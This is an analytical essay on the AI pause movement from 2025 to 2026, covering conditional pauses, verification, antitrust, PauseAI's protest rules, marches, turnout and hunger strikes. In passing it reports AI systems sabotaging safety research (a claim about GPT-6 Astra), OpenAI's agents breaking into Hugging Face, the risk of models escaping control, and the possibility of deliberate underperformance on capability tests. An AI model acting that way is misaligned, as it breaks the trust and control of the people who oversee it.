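A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by carrying on whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B pauses and 1 instead of 0 if B carries on. B faces the same choice, so both carry on and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused.

A conditional pause changes what each company is choosing between. A now decides whether to promise that it will pause if B does. If B promises too, both pause and A gets 3. If B refuses, A carries on and gets 1, which is what it would have got by refusing. So A can gain by promising and, on these numbers, can't lose. (This assumes that two promises really would start a pause, which needs somebody to set a date.)

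The request is therefore awkward to refuse. An executive who says that only competition keeps the company racing has no obvious reason to withhold the promise. Those who withhold it may expect to win the race and prefer that to a joint pause, or they may doubt that rivals would keep their word.

Some protesters would dispute the numbers. One sign at the November rally outside Anthropic read "In a race off a cliff, no one wins". If the winner's own AI is likely to escape its control, then carrying on alone might be worth only 2, less than the 3 from a joint pause. Each company would then want to pause as long as it expected the other to, and the problem would mostly be how to reassure each other. Whether a pause would hold therefore depends partly on how dangerous the executives really think their models are.

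### Verification, China and conditions that never arrive

Verification matters because a company could promise to pause and then carry on in secret. Suppose the table's numbers are real amounts and the other company catches the cheat with probability *q* and resumes its own work, leaving both with 1. On average, the cheat gets 4(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 4 − 3*q*. An honest company gets 3, so cheating gives a better result whenever the chance of getting caught is below one in three. If carrying on alone yields 10 instead of 4, cheating gives a better result unless that chance is at least 78%, so inspections must be more reliable when the gain from cheating is larger.

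Anthropic doubts that such inspectors exist yet. It wrote that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, that their inputs have many other uses, and that anyone who kept training while others stopped could take the lead. Large data centres are hard to hide, but an outside observer can't tell whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers. Anthropic cited the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as evidence that countries can solve such problems, but noted that the methods and trust behind such treaties took decades to build. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the idea as an extremely complex form of arms control.

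Axios reported that companies and policymakers also fear giving the lead to China, where open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are closing the gap. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. This objection has less force against a conditional pause, because no American company would have to stop if Chinese developers carried on. The pause might therefore never begin, but that is a poor reason to refuse to promise it.

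A promise that binds developers only if all of them agree has a considerable chance of never taking effect. If six developers must agree and each has an independent 80% chance of doing so, the chance that all six agree is only 26%. One refusal releases everybody, so the least cautious developer has a veto. Meanwhile, the others can take public credit for a promise that requires nothing of them, and pressure from protesters may even encourage them to focus on looking responsible.

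A company could also drop or revise its promise of a conditional pause just as the pause was about to take effect. Anthropic revised its scaling policy three more times in the three months after it dropped the old commitment. A signed contract or a law would be harder to drop.

Even a successful pause would have to end somehow, a problem Hassabis raised when he rejected the 2023 letter. Chips would keep improving during a long moratorium, so by the end somebody with modest means might be able to train a model that had once required a data centre. Anthropic says that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. The marchers' demand included auditors but left those details for later. Trazzi replied, in Campbell (2026), *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, that enforcement could follow once everyone had agreed. This order seems reasonable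 for a protest movement, which is better at getting executives to agree than at designing inspections, but it postpones most of the difficulty.

OpenAI's leaders have also talked about slowing down. Altman told reporters in July 2026 that pacing AI development was in everyone's interest. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI had also paused parts of its model development on its own that summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. So a leading company can stop alone for a short time, but it's much less clear that one would do so for a year, when a rival might use that time to overtake it.

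### Appealing to the staff

Employees are a plausible audience because many have said publicly that they are worried, though protesters probably can't rely on them to support the same remedy. More than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed the July letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that such agreement among bitter rivals was striking. But the signatories asked Washington to support international work on tools for pacing AI and did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that the many signatories he had talked to didn't want a pause.

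In *You Should Come to The AI Protest*, written before the July march, Mehta (2026) tried to persuade AI company employees to join. Mehta argued that the companies' own engineers, unlike nurses and artists, can say that they understand the technology, are building it and still want to slow down. Mehta also argued that they wouldn't be opposing their employers, because the companies had already "gestured at this in principle". Mehta admitted some risk to their reputations and suggested that they agree to come only if colleagues came too.

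That is a conditional promise on a smaller scale. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* goes further and proposes that researchers themselves, rather than their companies, pledge to pause their work under certain conditions. The pledge could take effect once enough colleagues had signed, without any chief executive's agreement. Researchers who kept it could still lose very well-paid jobs.

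### Anthropic on its flotation day

Ban RSI gave two reasons for rallying outside Anthropic on 19 November 2026. It said Anthropic had invested the most in recursive self-improvement and had pushed other companies towards it. Anthropic's shares also started trading that day, in what *Photos* (Malen, 2026) called a $1.5 trillion flotation, and Ban RSI thought it would be a shame if people talked only about the company's profits and not about the danger.

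Anthropic's own figures support part of the first reason. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that the best model let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. The company also gives each new model the same task of making a small training program run faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. Claude's average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026.

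These numbers show that Anthropic uses AI heavily to build AI, but not that it does so more than OpenAI or Google. That comparison would require the same measurements from all three companies. The claim that Anthropic pushed the others is even harder to check, and Raemon, who attended the rally, offered it only as a current impression. The Internet Governance Project (2026) disputes the premise that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. If it is right, a lead in RSI would be much less alarming.

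The proposed ban would set its limit at the capability of today's models. Ban RSI argues against waiting until AI is nearly superhuman, because nobody knows where that threshold is and a pause just short of it would be fragile. It suggests measuring power by both cost and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Cost matters because a company that can run the same model for a tenth of the price can run ten times as many copies on the same budget.

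Companies normally want their models to score well, but under such a ban a low score would let them keep using a new model for research. Ban RSI anticipates this and makes its measure depend on companies not underperforming deliberately. The ban would also be difficult to enforce, because a company controls its own copy of the model and could remove the safeguards. Outside testers would need access to what the company's researchers use internally.

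The exemption for safety research would also cause arguments. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how much of the gap was closed between what the weak supervisor could do alone and what the strong model could do when trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 in computing. This is safety research, but a method for training strong models without correct answers could also help make them stronger. Ban RSI would exempt only work that *clearly* doesn't make AI more powerful, and a regulator would have to decide whether experiments like this one qualify.

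Ban RSI wanted OpenAI, Anthropic and the other major labs to announce plans for avoiding RSI and to take steps that outsiders could verify, rather than asking Anthropic to pause alone. The plans might include urging competitors to follow or lobbying for a law. Flotation day was a good time to publicise this request, and KQED reported protests in New York as well. But Anthropic was probably less likely to agree that day, because a company that has just sold shares on the strength of its growth can't easily announce limits on that growth. Protesters who wanted a concession might have done better to press Anthropic before it wrote its prospectus.

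### Is the most safety-minded company the wrong target?

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed accounts of its risks, and in June it became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a coordinated way to pause. Protesting at Anthropic can look like punishing the company that has moved furthest in that direction. A commenter on Raemon's post argued that outsiders would find OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra more alarming than Claude because Astra had sabotaged safety research.

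Raemon answers that working hard on safety isn't enough if the plan can't succeed. As he understands it, Anthropic intends to race to build the most powerful AI it can still align, then use that AI to improve the world's position. He doesn't completely rule out the plan, and he thinks Amodei has real convictions. But he believes the company underestimates the technical problem and overestimates its ability to stop at the right point. Founders are often too optimistic, but a failed startup normally hurts few people. He also thinks Anthropic has lobbied for weak regulation, and so has achieved little by having a say in policy.

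Anthropic replies that a pause by one lab would change which lab leads but would not create the wider deliberation that's missing. It also warns that a slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up. These are fair objections to asking Anthropic to stop alone, but neither Stop the AI Race nor Ban RSI was asking for that.

On balance, Anthropic seems a sensible company to ask for a conditional pause, because it is the closest to agreeing and its agreement would make it harder for the others to refuse. The case for singling it out as the cause of the race is weaker. Much of the evidence against Anthropic also comes from figures it chose to publish, so protests against it may lead other companies to publish less.

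### Would a joint pause break competition law?

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

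American law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to hold back better products could qualify. Similar speeches by several executives aren't an agreement in themselves, so subscribers who sued would need evidence of coordination. A public promise in the form "we will if you will" carries the extra risk of being treated as an invitation to collude, even if no rival accepts. The Federal Trade Commission took action on that basis in 2006 against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, whose chief executive had told investors how the company would price if its main rival cooperated. The rival had not accepted.

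A safety motive may not by itself protect the companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Suspicion of the companies' motives makes a safety defense harder still. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of using safety to slow its rivals through regulation, which the company denies.

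Antitrust law generally allows competitors to lobby together for legislation, and a pause that a government orders is not a cartel. Labs would therefore take less legal risk by campaigning for a law, as Ban RSI suggests, than by privately agreeing to stop. A chief executive could also make the conditional promise subject to government approval. The antitrust objection is thus mainly a reason to involve governments before a pause begins, and protesters can still ask companies to push for a pause.

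### A supplier as the target: ASML

PauseAI has pressed ASML, a Dutch company that doesn't build AI models but is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. On 13 December 2025, about 25 people gathered in Amsterdam to ask ASML and the Dutch government to restrict who gets the machines. PauseAI (2025) wanted ASML to supply only customers who commit to a moratorium on superintelligence, accept checks by an independent regulator and require the same of their own business customers.

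That last condition matters because ASML sells to chipmakers such as TSMC in Taiwan, not to OpenAI or Anthropic. The restriction would have to pass from the chipmaker to the chip designer and on to the data centre before it reached an AI lab. But it could be enforced at a single point, unlike a promise from a chief executive. PauseAI also hoped that press coverage would show how fragile the chip supply chain is, and so how feasible a global treaty would be, according to its *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*.

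This kind of control has precedents. US rules have kept ASML from selling its extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019, Fortune (2024) reported. ASML has also assured Dutch officials that it could disable its machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan, according to NL Times' *ASML can remotely disable chip machines if China invades Taiwan* (2024). But governments pushed for these measures for national security reasons. ASML has little reason to turn away its best customers because protesters ask it to, so the Dutch government was the more important target. The machines that ASML had already delivered would also keep making chips unless somebody disabled them remotely.

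## The case for staying within the law

PauseAI asks everyone at its protests to obey the law. Lawful mass protest needs many people, and fewer will come if they might be arrested. A parent may have nobody else to collect the children, a researcher on a work visa could lose the right to stay in the country, and a lawyer may have to report a conviction to a professional body. Politicians who support a movement run a different risk, because their opponents can use anything it does against them.

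### PauseAI's rules

PauseAI's protest code of conduct has eight pledges. Participants promise to avoid physical and verbal aggression, treat police and bystanders with respect, and comply with all applicable laws. They also promise to follow police instructions unless these conflict with their rights or safety, and to report breaches of the code to organisers or the authorities. The last pledge, "Action over doom", is to concentrate on solutions.

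This goes well beyond non-violence, since someone who sits quietly in front of a company's door breaks the code without hurting anyone. Some supporters were unhappy with that. In 2024 people on PauseAI's Discord server discussed sit-ins and chaining themselves to AI developers' doors, according to a WIRED article quoted in Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?*. *Explaining the Joke*, an essay on why an unpopular disruptive protest might still work, says that PauseAI neither endorses nor engages in such protests.

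In 2026, after attacks on Sam Altman's home, PauseAI restated its position in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*. The1 article argues that violence and personal attacks are wrong whether or not they work. It also argues that a pause requires citizens, politicians and companies to agree, and that they need to trust one another enough to talk. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, and many of its staff and volunteers used to work in the technology industry, so they have some reason to think that people in the industry can change their minds.

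The argument about trust supports a ban on violence and intimidation better than a ban on all lawbreaking, because an employee who stepped around a seated protester could still be willing to talk to PauseAI the next day. PauseAI's better reason for forbidding sit-ins is that they might put off potential supporters.

Da Rui and Fournes (2026), in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, develop that reason. They describe a member of the European Parliament, Saskia Bricmont, who agreed with PauseAI but asked for more public support. They say politicians often hold back because speaking up alone is risky. Fournes compares them to fund managers, who keep their clients if they lose money along with everyone else but not if they lose it alone. With a respectable movement behind them, politicians would not be speaking up alone.

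Da Rui and Fournes draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that movements impress politicians by showing worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. An orderly march shows worthiness and can attract numbers, but it's a weak sign of commitment because it takes only an afternoon. Getting arrested shows more commitment, but PauseAI tries to show it in other ways, such as having volunteers write to and meet their representatives.

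They think a movement also needs radicals who widen the range of ideas that people will discuss, so they don't claim that every group should follow PauseAI's rules. But they think PauseAI itself would lose credibility if the public saw it as radical. This makes their case easier to defend, because they don't have to show that civil disobedience never helps.

However, obeying the law doesn't guarantee trust. Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, which runs separately from the rest of the network, publicly confronts people for working at AI companies. A commenter on da Rui and Fournes' essay complained that her personal attacks made it hard for others in AI safety to work with the group, and that the shared name harmed both organisations. A PauseAI US employee defended confronting people who join the companies, saying it is morally wrong to work there.

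### Three marches

PauseAI's British chapter organised the London march of 28 February 2026 with Pull the Plug and smaller groups, including Assemble, which campaigns for citizens' assemblies. In England, organisers must normally tell the police a march's date, time and route at least six clear days in advance, and the police can impose conditions. A march can therefore hold up traffic without anyone committing an offence. This one briefly stopped traffic on a main road near King's Cross station.

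Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes a march from OpenAI's office past those of Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. At each stop a host warmed up the crowd and introduced guest speakers. The PauseAI invitation had mentioned only the demand for a pause in principle, but the speakers covered much more. Irina Tavera of PauseAI warned about autonomous weapons. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store pricing, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI.

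A march can also reach people who happen to be nearby. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer recalls a lawyer who saw the march passing and walked alongside the stewards to ask what it was for. He used AI every day to draft documents and admitted he was worried about his own job. He might have been less curious if the marchers had blocked his way to work.

After the march, people shared a hot meal and held an assembly. Pull the Plug wants legally binding citizens' assemblies on AI, whose members are usually drawn by lot so that they resemble the population. The marchers weren't a representative group, so their assembly was more useful for keeping new supporters involved than for finding out what the public wants. Da Rui and Fournes write that participants who had come because of present-day harms ended up favouring a pause "of their own accord". Someone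 who was there disputed this in the comments, saying that tables of about eight people had listed their concerns, one person had combined the lists, and nobody seemed to have changed their mind. The commenter was sympathetic enough to PauseAI to be considering a donation, which makes this account more believable.

Stop The AI Race planned three hours of rallying and walking for the San Francisco march of 21 March, starting at noon, with food in Dolores Park afterwards. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the speakers included Elmore and Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The July march set off from OpenAI's headquarters, according to *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026). It had a marching band and passed the baseball stadium during a game. Sloan called the mood "goofy and polite". No one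 seems to have been arrested at any of the three marches.

### How many people came?

| March | Organisers' and supporters' figures | Reporters' and participants' figures |
|---|---|---|
| London, 28 February 2026 | PauseAI: more than 300. Pull the Plug: 500 over the whole day, including the assembly. Extinction Rebellion UK: thousands | Transformer: about 300 at the peak |
| San Francisco, 21 March 2026 | Stop The AI Race: 189, on its event page | Campbell: dozens outside Anthropic. Transformer: "between a few dozen and a couple hundred" |
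| San Francisco, 11 July 2026 | Michaël Trazzi, beforehand: about 200 expected | Hunter: hundreds. Sloan: "low hundreds" |

The claim that thousands attended in London is almost certainly wrong, since even the two main organisers claimed far fewer. Pull the Plug's figure of 500 is compatible with a peak of 300 because people came and went. The figure of 189 for San Francisco is probably the number of people who registered online, some of whom may have stayed at home while other people turned up without registering.

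Futurism reported that Trazzi called the March protest the biggest AI safety protest in US history. That could well be true, and if so, the earlier ones were small. Turnout has also fallen at times. Torrez counted only about two dozen people outside Dreamforce in September.

### Marching with people who have other worries

In London, a group of picture-book authors and illustrators carried a flag reading "AI is the thief of everything", and many marchers talked about data centres and water. Another marcher, who had a master's degree in computational intelligence, worried about extinction. A director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other problems with AI. When his chapter talks to politicians and journalists, it tries to bring the conversation back to extinction.

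Elmore has called for a "broad church" that includes artists and writers. She argues that nobody has to decide which harm matters most because a pause would address all of them. That's too optimistic, because a pause on training stronger models would leave today's models in use, which illustrators say are already replacing them. A pause would probably slow data centre construction, but companies would still need many new centres to serve existing customers. People with these worries can reasonably support a pause, but they'd need other laws as well.

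The political case for campaigning on a broad range of AI concerns is better. Transformer cites a 2025 Seismic poll in which extinction ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group, so it may be a very long time before everyone puts extinction first. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First argues that people who already feel AI's effects will fight hardest, and that the AI safety movement can't match the industry's money without allies. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about extinction but wants campaigners to start with parents and people living near proposed data centres.

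But a broad march can disappoint both people who want to hear about extinction and people who don't. In *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, a London marcher, sayyesdono, disliked the "doomer" speeches and thought they were hype for the technology. Another complained in a comment under da Rui and Fournes' essay that a PauseAI speaker had not mentioned extinction at all. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, said in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that climate groups can disagree about a great deal because they share the goal of limiting warming. AI protesters have no goal that they all accept, though the demand for a pause came closest on the London march.

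### Could a popular movement backfire?

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), the policy writer Anton Leicht says he thinks that people worried about AI safety should not build a popular movement, even a lawful one. He points out that useful policies change as the technology changes, whereas a movement needs a simple demand, and supporters may feel betrayed if leaders replace it. He gives the example of a pause at the level of GPT-4, which he says would already be unworkable. Campaigners also can't easily show progress. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and change tactics if the number doesn't fall, but nobody can observe a small drop in the risk of extinction.

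Leicht expects such a movement to drift towards causes with more popular appeal, like hostility to big technology companies. Politicians could then satisfy it with laws that do little about the most severe risks.

Leicht also fears that organising would make existing public support look fake. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a bill. He thinks senators voted this way partly because they believed the opposition to the moratorium was genuine. Politicians treat a few thousand activists as a sign of what millions of others think, but activists are weaker evidence of public opinion if a wealthy donor paid to recruit them. He adds that opponents would blame AI safety researchers for whatever the protesters did.

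He would prefer several narrow groups, each speaking for people who share a concern, such as artists worried about copyright or workers worried about their jobs. His model is Encode, a youth group that has campaigned against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

PauseAI's record gives some evidence against his first argument. Its protesters made the GPT-4 demand themselves in 2024, but by 2026 they were asking for a conditional pause, and PauseAI had kept growing. A larger movement might find such changes harder, but most supporters seem to care more about pausing than about the exact threshold. Miller, who directs the British chapter, also argues that having the demand for a pause in the group's name protects it against drift.

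Leicht's worry about blame has held up better. The man arrested over an April 2026 attack on Altman's house had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord. PauseAI has a code of conduct and condemned the attack at once, but reporters still mentioned the connection.

Outsiders could also take over a movement's demands. One commenter on da Rui and Fournes' essay said AI companies might set up a sham safety consortium, win it an exemption from a pause and use it to shut out competitors. Da Rui replied that clear demands and well-trained local organisers would help members recognise such a scheme. A PauseAI volunteer gave the example of a colleague with experience of climate campaigning who, when someone proposed guidelines for ethical investment in AI, warned within minutes that companies could use them for greenwashing. That's encouraging, but the industry has not yet seriously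 tried to take over PauseAI.

### Public opinion and turnout

Many more people share the protesters' worries than join their marches. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll published in October, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

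The San Francisco Bay Area has roughly 6 million adults. If they share the national view, nearly 4 million of them think AI is developing too fast, and a march of 200 people attracts about one in 20,000 of that group. Even people who work on the problem rarely turn out. According to *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, only a little over 1,000 people had committed to a proposed march on Washington, fewer than the number working in AI safety. Elmore thinks this is because people who understand the issue "tend to not like protesting".

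The polls suggest that lawful protest could grow a lot, but they don't show that it will. A person can answer "too fast" in a few seconds and still vote entirely on the price of food. The Seismic result about extinction also suggests that many people who tell pollsters they're concerned about human survival worry more about other effects of AI. A PauseAI Australia volunteer saw this gap between concern and action when a politician's assistant claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI, although Australian polls showed widespread concern.

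### The 3.5% figure

Campaigners who hope for a mass movement often cite the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compiled data on violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government or win territorial independence. Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed after at least 3.5% of the population took part in its largest event.

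The United States has about 343 million people, so 3.5% is about 12 million. No AI protest has come close to that. *No Kings organizers tout record global turnout* (Waxmann, Flores and Pederson, 2026) reports that organisers of the "No Kings" protests against President Trump in March 2026 claimed more than 8 million participants. That is about 2.3% of the US population, though some of the events were in other countries. An AI protest would have to be about 50% larger to reach the threshold.

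In Britain, 3.5% of the population is about 2.4 million people. Miller says that attendance at the British chapter's protests has doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, attendance would grow from 300 people in February 2026 to 2.4 million in autumn 2033, after 13 doublings. PauseAI's rally in November 2026 drew about 1,000 people, more than the 700 or so expected from this trend. But there have been too few protests to predict much about the next seven years from the trend, and many of the marchers expect dangerous AI sooner than that.

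Chenoweth has warned against treating the 3.5% figure as a law. Most successful campaigns never reached it, and Bahrain's uprising of 2011 failed despite exceeding it. Chenoweth, quoted in the Commons Library, also describes large protests as usually "the tip of the iceberg", with much wider support underneath. If so, a protest of 12 million people without that support might achieve much less. The critic Alexei Anisin argues that the data omit some failed nonviolent uprisings, according to the encyclopedia entry *3.5% rule*. Omitting failures would make nonviolent protest look more reliable than it is.

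The figure is also hard to apply to companies. A government needs soldiers, police and officials to carry out its orders, and they may refuse when their friends and relatives are in the crowd. An AI company needs engineers, investors, chips and electricity, and marchers who provide none of these have nothing to withhold from it. If a few hundred of its best researchers resigned, that could damage the company more than a march by a million outsiders.

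Protesters who want governments to regulate AI are closer to Chenoweth's cases, but they're asking a government to change a policy rather than give up power, which ought to take fewer people. But a treaty would also need China's agreement, and the Chinese government doesn't allow anything like the London march.

### Are polite marches easy to ignore?

After attending a small, brief PauseAI protest, Trazzi came to think that campaigners put pressure on a company by coming every day and "actually being annoying", as he told Transformer. He has a point about companies, since many of Anthropic's staff aren't in the office on a Saturday, and those who are can wait for a march to leave.

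PauseAI mostly defends its marches as a way to show politicians that voters care. Politicians have more reason than companies to notice, because they need votes, but the three marches mainly made demands of chief executives. PauseAI's reasoning would favour marches that address politicians and use company offices at most as a location.

*Go Mobilize*, a study of protests against genetically modified crops, finds that AI protests have likewise attracted more coverage than their size would suggest. *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Independent* and *MIT Technology Review* all covered the London march. The study gives less reason to expect that protests will change companies directly, because AI developers respond less to short-term profits than biotechnology firms did. It also identifies the lack of political allies as the main obstacle AI protests faced.

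Da Rui and Fournes add that a shocking event can suddenly bring huge numbers of people into a movement, but only if organisers are already in place. Miller imagines a million people marching in Westminster after a serious AI accident. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which was a modest test of the theory. Protests had grown by November, but only to around a thousand people. The break-in hurt nobody, so it may not have been shocking enough.

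Miller's other plan needs far fewer people. He wants 20 volunteers in each British constituency to email their MP and attend meetings together. Across 650 constituencies, that comes to 13,000 people, or about 0.02% of the population. His model is the American sugar lobby, which once kept a politician's phone ringing for five weeks. An MP who has never had a letter about AI would notice 20 constituents in the office. But the sugar callers were defending local jobs, and mayors called to support them. Mayors may be less helpful to a campaign against AI, because some may want a data centre in their area.

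## Street theatre and hunger strikes

Five or ten protesters are too few to impress a politician with their numbers, and they can't stop anyone from getting to work without breaking the law. They can still give photographers a striking image, as the marchers with the papier-mâché handshake did in San Francisco. They can also tell a story in which a well-known company has done something wrong, as PauseAI mainly did in its mock trial of Google, or visibly endure hardship for their protest, as the hunger strikers outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind did.

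### Google on trial in King's Cross

On 30 June 2025 PauseAI held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London offices, with a judge, a jury and Google as the defendant. It accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. PauseAI set out its case in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, arguing that Google's late and incomplete first report violated the spirit of its promise to assess risks, and that its silence about government testers explicitly broke its promise of openness.

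PauseAI had expected more than 100 people and afterwards called the event its biggest protest yet. Louis Bergman, who lobbies Congress on AI, flew in from Philadelphia to take part. The local newspaper had covered the group since 2023, when two men demonstrated in the same neighbourhood. It ran a preview of the event (Foot, in *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI*) and a report.

Loubser's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* began with the protesters' warning that AI could wipe everybody out. Bergman told the paper that AI would "kill you and your kids". The article mentioned the Seoul promises later, in two sentences. Ella Hughes, who organised the protest, also talked about German law graduates struggling to find work. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said that the company continued to "evolve our model testing and reporting", which didn't answer the question about governments.

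The trial got PauseAI into the paper, but readers learned little about the case against Google. The speakers were partly responsible. They said both that everyone is going to die and that a safety report was a month late, and a reporter will naturally start with the first claim.

The mock trial still had advantages over a placard, which can fit an accusation but little evidence. To stage a trial, organisers have to name a defendant, a particular act and the rule it broke. Passers-by who have never heard of a model card know roughly what they're watching. They can also decide whether Google kept its word, which is a fairly easy question, without having any opinion on the risk of human extinction.

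*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 British lawmakers made much the same charge in August 2025, in an open letter that PauseAI published. The trial may not have persuaded any of them, since PauseAI could have approached them without it, but the charge was specific enough for politicians to sign as well as for a mock jury to consider.

PauseAI wrote the charge and supplied the judge, so nobody could have expected an acquittal, and a sceptical onlooker might dismiss good evidence for that reason. Organisers can reduce this problem by having someone argue the company's real defence as well as possible (here, that the March release was experimental). A mock trial can also suggest that Google broke the law, when the Seoul commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty. Some people will also find a mock trial outside an office building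 too silly to take seriously, which is a problem for a group warning about extinction.

Street theatre can protest AI without accusing anyone. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) describes "A Vigil for Humanity", which Stop AI held at San Francisco City Hall at the end of 2025. Members held lanterns and prayed for the protection of every human life, including those of AI company employees. OpenAI had locked down its offices a month earlier because of fears about Sam Kirchner, so Stop AI had good reason to tell those employees that it wished them no harm, which would have been hard to convey with a mock trial.

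### Guido Reichstadter at Anthropic

Reichstadter began his hunger strike on 1 September 2025, sitting outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters and counting the days on a chalkboard. He was 45 and had left Stop AI the month before, amid internal disputes. In April 2022 he had fasted for two weeks to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency.

Reichstadter had three demands, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*. He wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives by developing AI, and to use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations. He also wanted Dario Amodei to explain why he believed he had the right to risk other people's lives. On the first day, Reichstadter left a letter with the lobby's security guard asking Amodei for a meeting. He later said he would fast until Amodei agreed to meet him.

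Reichstadter also hoped to reach Anthropic's staff. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said, referring to the biblical story in which God agrees to spare Sodom if Abraham can find ten righteous people there.

Morgan writes that Anthropic did not respond and that Reichstadter ended his hunger strike after 30 days. Business Insider, The Verge and Futurism covered the strike. In *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*, Wilkins quoted Reichstadter as saying that the companies were "consciously endangering my life, my family's life, all of our lives". His closing statement accused them of a "malignant conspiracy" protected by corrupt governments. An Anthropic employee with doubts about the company could have sympathised with the first remark but probably not the second. Reichstadter has since fasted at City Hall and joined blockades.

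### Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet at DeepMind

Trazzi, then 29, started his own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London on 5 September, in support of Reichstadter. He asked Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies in the West and China did the same. He told Waite (2025), in *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’*, that he had looked for a demand that would both improve the world and be something Hassabis "might actually do, or agree to, in the next couple of weeks".

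Sheremet travelled from Amsterdam and joined on the third day. He had dropped out of a master's degree in AI before finishing his thesis because he had come to think the main problem was companies racing to build human-level systems, rather than a technical one. He told Waite that Hassabis himself had said the technology DeepMind was developing might kill everyone. Sheremet argued that someone who says such things should act accordingly.

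On 11 September Trazzi announced that he had fainted and was ending his strike on the advice of two doctors. Sheremet was still fasting two days later, but the London strike ended before Reichstadter's did, Davis writes. DeepMind did not respond to the strikers, according to Morgan, although Trazzi said that a close colleague of Hassabis had passed on his letter.

Waite reports that several researchers from DeepMind and from Meta's nearby offices stopped to talk to the London strikers, while many more walked past with their eyes on the ground. The Telegraph, Sky News, Le Monde and The Verge covered the strike.

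### Elliot Callender's eight conditions

Callender, 22, began his hunger strike outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026, four days after the company went public. His central demand was that Anthropic stop working on recursive self-improvement (RSI). Davis notes that Anthropic had told regulators earlier that month that its technology had passed a threshold at which it needed precautions against RSI.

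TechSpot reported that Callender had listed eight conditions and would stop if any one of them came about.

| Condition | Who could bring it about |
|---|---|
| A warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on every Anthropic product | Anthropic |
| Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and spends at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a bilateral treaty | Anthropic |
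| Ratification of a treaty that halts further AI research, development and training | Governments |
| Use of executive powers to halt RSI within the country | California or the federal government |
| A credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions | Researchers |
| He decides that his time would be better spent on something else, such as ways to improve human cognition | Callender |
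| His health deteriorates past limits he has set | Callender |
| Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours | Nobody in particular |

Half of these conditions are unrelated to persuading a company or a government. They're partly a way of saying when he would stop anyway, which is sensible. But a single demand is easier to remember, and TechSpot's headline mentioned only the warning.

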